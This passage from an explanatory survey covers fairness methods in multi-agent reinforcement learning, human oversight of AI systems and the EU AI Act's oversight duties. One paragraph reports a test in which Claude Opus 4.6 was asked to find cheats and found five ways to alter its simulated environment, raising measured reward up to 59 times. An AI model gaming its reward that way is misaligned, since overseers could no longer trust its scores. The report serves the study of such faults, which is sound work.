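La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, compare groups instead of individuals. Their method, Fair-PPO, subtracts a penalty from the usual PPO objective. In its simplest form, the penalty is a multiple of

p|Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₀| + q|V̄₁ − V̄₀|

The fairness term compares group 1, whose members have a sensitive attribute such as a physical impairment, with group 0, whose members do not. The weight p applies to the gap between the groups' average returns in the last episode (Ḡ), and q applies to the gap between the average returns they can expect from now on (V̄). Other forms of the term compare only members with the same legitimate need, or test whether an agent's return would change if its sensitive attribute changed. The paper does not prove that training will close the gap.

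In a simulated hospital where about 300 patients arrive each day, three learning agents direct patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. The penalty concerns the patients, some of whom have impairments that slow them down. FEN and SOTO serve as comparisons.

| Training | Patients treated per day | Gap between the groups' rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | 105.92 | 6.83 |
| **Fair-PPO, p = 0.25, q = 0.5** | 105.84 | 6.62 |
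| **Fair-PPO, p = 0.25, q = 0.25** | 105.74 | 6.98 |
| **Fair-PPO, p = 0.5, q = 0.25** | 68.69 | 5.31 |
| **FEN** | 223.17 | 11.76 |
| **SOTO** | 240.03 | 9.10 |

The fairest version cut the gap by 22%, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. Lowering one group's rewards reduces the penalty as much as raising the other's, and a hospital that treated nobody would have no gap. SOTO left a larger gap but treated more than three times as many patients as the fairest version. The figures don't show whether patients with impairments were better off under SOTO or the fairest version, because they give the gap but not each group's rewards.

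An average can also hide exclusion within a group. If two patients with impairments get 12 and 0, and two without get 6 each, both groups average 6 and the penalty is zero. La Malfa and colleagues caution that a single attribute can't capture the complexity of real situations, and that their findings should not be a direct basis for policy.

### Showing a language model the equality score

In the cooking game, a language model received fairness figures while writing reward programs, but it was not tested without them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* makes that comparison in a related task, where the model writes the agents' policies directly. Ten agents run the same program, and the model revises it three times. In one condition, the model receives only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also receives figures for efficiency, equality, sustainability (how late in the episode agents still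 find apples) and peace (how many agents remain in play). The stated goal in both conditions is to maximise reward, and the extra figures are given only as information.

In Clean-up, the extra figures raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 and its equality score from 0.13 to 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.6's efficiency rose from 1.14 to 1.37 and its equality score from −0.47 to 0.09. In Gathering, a simpler apple game, the figures made little difference to efficiency.

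Too little cleaning and too much both lower average reward, so average reward alone can't show which of two opposite corrections is needed. Too little cleaning also lowers sustainability, while too much lowers equality because the cleaners earn less than the agents who harvest. With this information, the model wrote programs that changed the number of cleaners as pollution rose and fell. Attention to fairness helped the group here, but the experiment added four measures at once, so it does not isolate the effect of equality. It also covers only three runs for each setting.

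The equality score, which is one minus the Gini index, is unreliable in Clean-up because cleaning subtracts 1 from an agent's reward, leaving some agents with negative returns. Two agents with returns of 3 and −2, for example, have a score of −1.5, and one of the model's first attempts scored −15.9. The average score can therefore rise partly because returns move away from zero.

### What a fairness term takes for granted

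All of these methods need a list of whose returns to count. If agent 3 is missing from it, the minimum and the logarithmic rule select X, just as the sum does. Fair-PPO also needs a group label for each agent or patient, and it can't account for a disadvantage that nobody has recorded.

The returns on the list also have to be comparable. In the Harvest game with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5, a method that equalises returns would require the low-reward agents to eat three times as many apples as the others. This could be fair if they benefit less from each apple, since they may need more apples to do equally well. But if the designers merely recorded their rewards on a different scale, they would get three times as many apples for no reason. The logarithmic rule avoids this problem, because multiplying all of one agent's returns by the same number doesn't change how the rule ranks outcomes, but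 the ranking still depends on where zero is set.

Finally, fairness terms need truthful measurements of what each outcome is worth to each agent. Suppose the choice is between Y and an allocation that gives the three agents 10, 10 and 2 apples. The logarithmic rule picks Y, whose product is 216, over the other allocation, whose product is 200. If agent 1 falsely claims that Y is worth only 5 to it, Y's product drops to 180, so the rule picks the other allocation and agent 1 gets 10 apples instead of 6. Under the minimum rule, agent 1 would have to claim a value below 2 to change the choice. When people supplied the feedback, rules that protect the worst-off could also be manipulated by false reports.

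A simulator that records returns itself makes such lies harder, but only if agents can't alter the record. In a separate test, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* had Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to cheat by changing the simulated environment from within its program. The model found five, which raised the measured reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social scores.

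## What checks by people can and cannot catch

When a program can raise its fairness scores by altering the simulator, somebody has to compare those scores with what the agents did. Developers often call this keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person checks or corrects the system at some point. The phrase covers several jobs, and people doing any of them will miss some faults.

| Stage | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
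|---|---|---|
| **Choosing indicators** | The score has no measure of equality | The fitted reward gives one agent more weight because of a coincidence in the recorded runs |
| **Labelling behaviour** | A run scores well although one agent blocks another | An agent goes short over many runs, but each clip looks harmless |
| **Reading the learned weights** | Being near the apples counts double for agent 1 | The reward is higher in the corner where agent 1 always starts |
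| **Reviewing each agent's results before release** | One agent has almost no return | A planner would punish an agent for defecting, but the agent never defects in the tests |
| **Intervening in use** | An agent suddenly blocks a path that others need | A small disadvantage in each decision adds up over months |
| **Hearing complaints** | People suffer a loss that nobody thought to measure | People don't know that a system turned them down |

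Designers can easily change indicators and weights before training, but nobody can see the resulting behaviour yet. Later checks show the behaviour but often not its cause. Labellers can also introduce new faults by deliberately misreporting. Complaints help only people, since an artificial agent that gets no apples cannot object unless its designers give it a way to.

### A review of returns before release

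Suppose a reviewer is checking four equally able agents that learned to pick apples using a reward inferred from data. For comparison, the reviewer trains the same agents with each rewarded only for the apples it picks itself. The reviewer then trains a third group on the learned reward, with the starting places of agents 1 and 4 swapped. The numbers below are invented averages over many episodes.

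| Training | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own apples only** | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 34 |
| **Learned reward** | 15 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 44 |
| **Learned reward, starting places exchanged** | 1 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 44 |

The learned reward raises the total by 29%, so a reviewer who looked only at the total would approve it. The first two rows show that the learned reward causes agent 4's low return, because the same agent does well without that reward. The third row shows that the low return depends on the starting place, because agent 1 gets the low return after the exchange.

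If the reviewer moved the trained agents without retraining them, agent 1 might do badly in agent 4's corner only because it had never been there.

The reviewer should also run the swap test on the reward function itself, exchanging the labels, positions and apples of agents 1 and 4 in a recorded scene. A function that gives extra reward for apples in one corner passes this test, because agent 4 would get the same extra reward if it stood there. Exchanging the agents' starting places and retraining reveals the advantage of starting near that corner, so a review needs both tests.

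If agent 4's return had stayed low in the new starting place, the next step would be to restart training several times with different random seeds. If a different agent loses out each time, the reward probably doesn't depend on which agent is which but still allows one to be excluded, as the plain sum does when it selects outcome X. If agent 4 loses out every time, the cause is more likely a lasting difference between the agents, or a reward that treats them differently.

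A reviewer can't learn from these tests whether one apple is enough. Someone should set a minimum before seeing the results, when they are less tempted to choose a standard that the system already meets. If agent 4 is slower than the others, someone also has to decide whether to exchange speeds as well as labels.

### Putting a learned rule to the vote

Another way to judge a rule is to ask the people who have to live under it. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to divide money in a way that most players would vote for.

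Groups of four people played games of ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount (2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group). The players privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them.

The learned rule competed against three standard ones. The table shows how each would divide the fund if the richest player gave 5 of their 10 coins and the other three players each gave all 4 of theirs. The fund would then be 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins.

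| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the learned rule over this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict egalitarian** (equal shares) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66% |
| **Libertarian** (own contribution plus growth) | 8.0 | 6.4 | 61% |
| **Liberal egalitarian** (in proportion to the fraction of coins given) | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54% |

The researchers built neural networks that imitated earlier players and predicted their votes. The program then adjusted its rule to win as many of these simulated votes as it could. The learned rule was broadly similar to the liberal egalitarian one, but it gave players almost nothing unless they contributed about half their coins. New participants then played under the learned rule and one rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

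In the closest contest, the paper reports that the learned rule won 54.5% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, but the paper's counts for each condition add up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8%. The lead depended on how equal the players' starting coins were. The learned rule won 64.5% of the votes when everyone started with 10 coins, but 43.5% when one player had 10 and the others had only 2. The researchers found no reliable difference between the rules when they combined the two most unequal conditions.

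The learned rule won 63% of the votes against people who divided the fund themselves, even though the researchers had trained these 61 former players for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won.

The voting procedure gave players no reason to lie. A rule's chance of being used in the last few rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so voting for the less preferred rule could only hurt the voter. But an honest vote does not necessarily favour the fairer rule. The best predictor of a player's vote was whether they thought the rule would make them personally better off. Players also judged the learned rule more transparent and predictable than equal shares, even though equal shares is about the simplest rule possible. They may have rated the learned rule highly on these qualities because they already liked it.

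Koster and colleagues warn that their method could let a majority impose its preferences on a minority. They consider this less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one. They suggest designers could add constraints to protect particular groups, and they want people to have the final say on whether to use a rule.

The same paper shows how the danger could arise with a second learned rule, which the researchers trained with simulated players that only tried to maximise their own earnings. In unequal games, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players and neglected the richest. Real players preferred the original learned rule by 57% to 43%, because the neglected player soon stopped contributing and everyone earned less. Their preference protected the richest player because the others needed that player's coins, so it wouldn't protect a minority with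 nothing to withhold.

The neglectful rule would also have passed a test that swaps the players' labels. The researchers designed the network to treat the four seats alike, so it could not learn to give nothing to Player 2 on the basis of seat number. But its inputs included how many coins each player started with, and in the unequal games only one player had 10, so it could single out that player without using a seat number. An auditor has to compare outcomes for rich and poor players as well as swap their labels.

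### Guiding one agent to steer the rest

Voters choose between finished rules, but a person could also try to steer agents while they are still learning. Guiding every agent in a large group is often impractical. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) guide a single agent and rely on the others to adapt to it.

Every agent learns from the reward for the team's task. The target also gets a reward for an extra goal:

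target: U_task + U_extra

everyone else: U_task

An additional network combines what the target agent observes with a measure of progress towards the extra goal, and passes the result to the part of the agent that estimates how good its options are. The extra goal is meant to select one solution when a team has several equally good ones, and it must not conflict with the task.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, suits this well because teams can succeed with many different conventions for giving hints. The researchers chose one convention that people use and rewarded only the target for following it. The team trained with this reward settled on the convention, while teams trained without the reward mostly did not.

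The method also helped in a simulated navigation game, where guided agents that learned independently completed the task about as well as agents that trained together. In both games, guiding all the agents gave similar results on the main task but often failed to reach the extra goal. Rewarding the target without the additional network reached the extra goal but harmed the main task. These results come from five random seeds in two small test environments, and the method assumes designers know how the agents affect one another.

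The paper has no rule for choosing which agent to guide. Liu and colleagues picked one themselves and kept the same one throughout each scenario to make the comparisons cleaner, so their results don't show whether guiding a different agent would have worked as well. They leave better criteria to future work and suggest empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens, as one possible basis.

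This method could favour one agent over another, although the experiments did not test for that. Suppose two agents can pick 20 apples in two ways, with agent 1 getting 14 and agent 2 getting 6, or the reverse. Both are equally good for the team. If a designer adds the goal of agent 1 going to the richest tree first, that goal does not conflict with the task, but the team may settle on the division that favours agent 1. The team's total would stay the same. With a different extra goal, a designer could use the same method to move the team towards an even division, if one is available. A reviewer therefore needs to know who chose the target and the extra goal, and what each agent gets with and without the guidance.

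### How well overseers perform

All of these checks depend on people noticing a problem and acting on it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a biased one.

In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that people overseeing a system followed its recommendations in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased system.

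The 55% is hard to interpret by itself. If each decision was a choice between two candidates, a person who ignored the advice would still agree with it about half the time. An early account by the centre's EU Policy Lab (2024) described the overseers as largely ignoring the advice, while a later one (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stressed that they were equally likely to follow either system. The distinction matters for the remedy, because warnings about trusting AI too much won't help people who are following their own biases.

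Participants' decisions showed less gender bias when they used the fair AI, although their own biases still had an effect. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. This suggests repairing a learned reward before relying on people to correct the agents' decisions one at a time. The hospital case also supports this approach, since doctors did little to correct the biased risk score.

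Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a broader case against relying on overseers. Green found two main flaws in the 41 policies he examined. First, people generally can't do the job the policies give them, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Complaint procedures add to the problem by leaving it to the people harmed to discover and contest the harm.

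Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Workload is a practical obstacle to case-by-case oversight. Hindi (2025) quotes him in *Green* as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

Oversight does sometimes work. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes child-welfare experts in the UK who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice. But it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The experts may have done better because they knew things about a family that their algorithm didn't. If so, a table of each agent's returns may help a reviewer more than an explanation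 of the reward, because the table contains information missing from the team's score.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly trials that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer received the table of returns, but not that the reviewer would notice a problem in it.

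The organisation could test a reviewer by mixing 5 deliberately biased rewards with 15 sound ones and asking the reviewer to find the biased ones. A reviewer who rejected 45% of rewards regardless of quality would catch about 2 of the biased ones and reject about 7 of the sound ones. The test should therefore count wrongful rejections as well as catches.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, which are the organisations that develop or market these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

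- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The measures for human oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

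*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers, because a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause automation bias. An overseer at a bank may know about the bias but have too little time to resist it.

Article 14 does not require a table of returns or a swap test before release, but providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also allows deployers, and providers of other systems, to process sensitive personal data for this purpose where strictly necessary. This permission matters because a reviewer can't compare the returns of two groups without knowing who belongs to which.

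The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for uses listed in Annex III had been due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The new dates are in the amended *Article 113*.

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| **Uses listed in Annex III**, including employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
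| **Products under Annex I**, such as medical devices and machinery | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
| **Systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market or in use when the duties begin** | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems that are on the market before the duties take effect must meet them only if their design later changes significantly. Retraining agents on a new reward might count as such a change.

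Under the amendment, the EU's AI Office can also use its investigative powers after a complaint about a system it supervises directly. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents about a system from the authorities that monitor the market, which can get them from the provider or deployer. A person who suspects discrimination may therefore not have to obtain all the evidence alone, which addresses part of Green's objection.

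A multi-agent reward would not by itself fall under Article 14 of the AI Act, because the human oversight duty applies to AI systems and a reward is only part of how a developer trains one. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), which should cover simulations like the apple game. But if a company used such a reward to train agents that screen job applicants, the system would probably be high-risk, and the company would have to make it possible for people to oversee it. Borderline cases are harder to judge because the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss.

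Even in a high-risk system, Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and gives artificial agents no claim to a fair return. An agent's low return matters under the article only when a person bears the loss, for example if each agent bids for shifts for a worker and one worker's agent never wins any.
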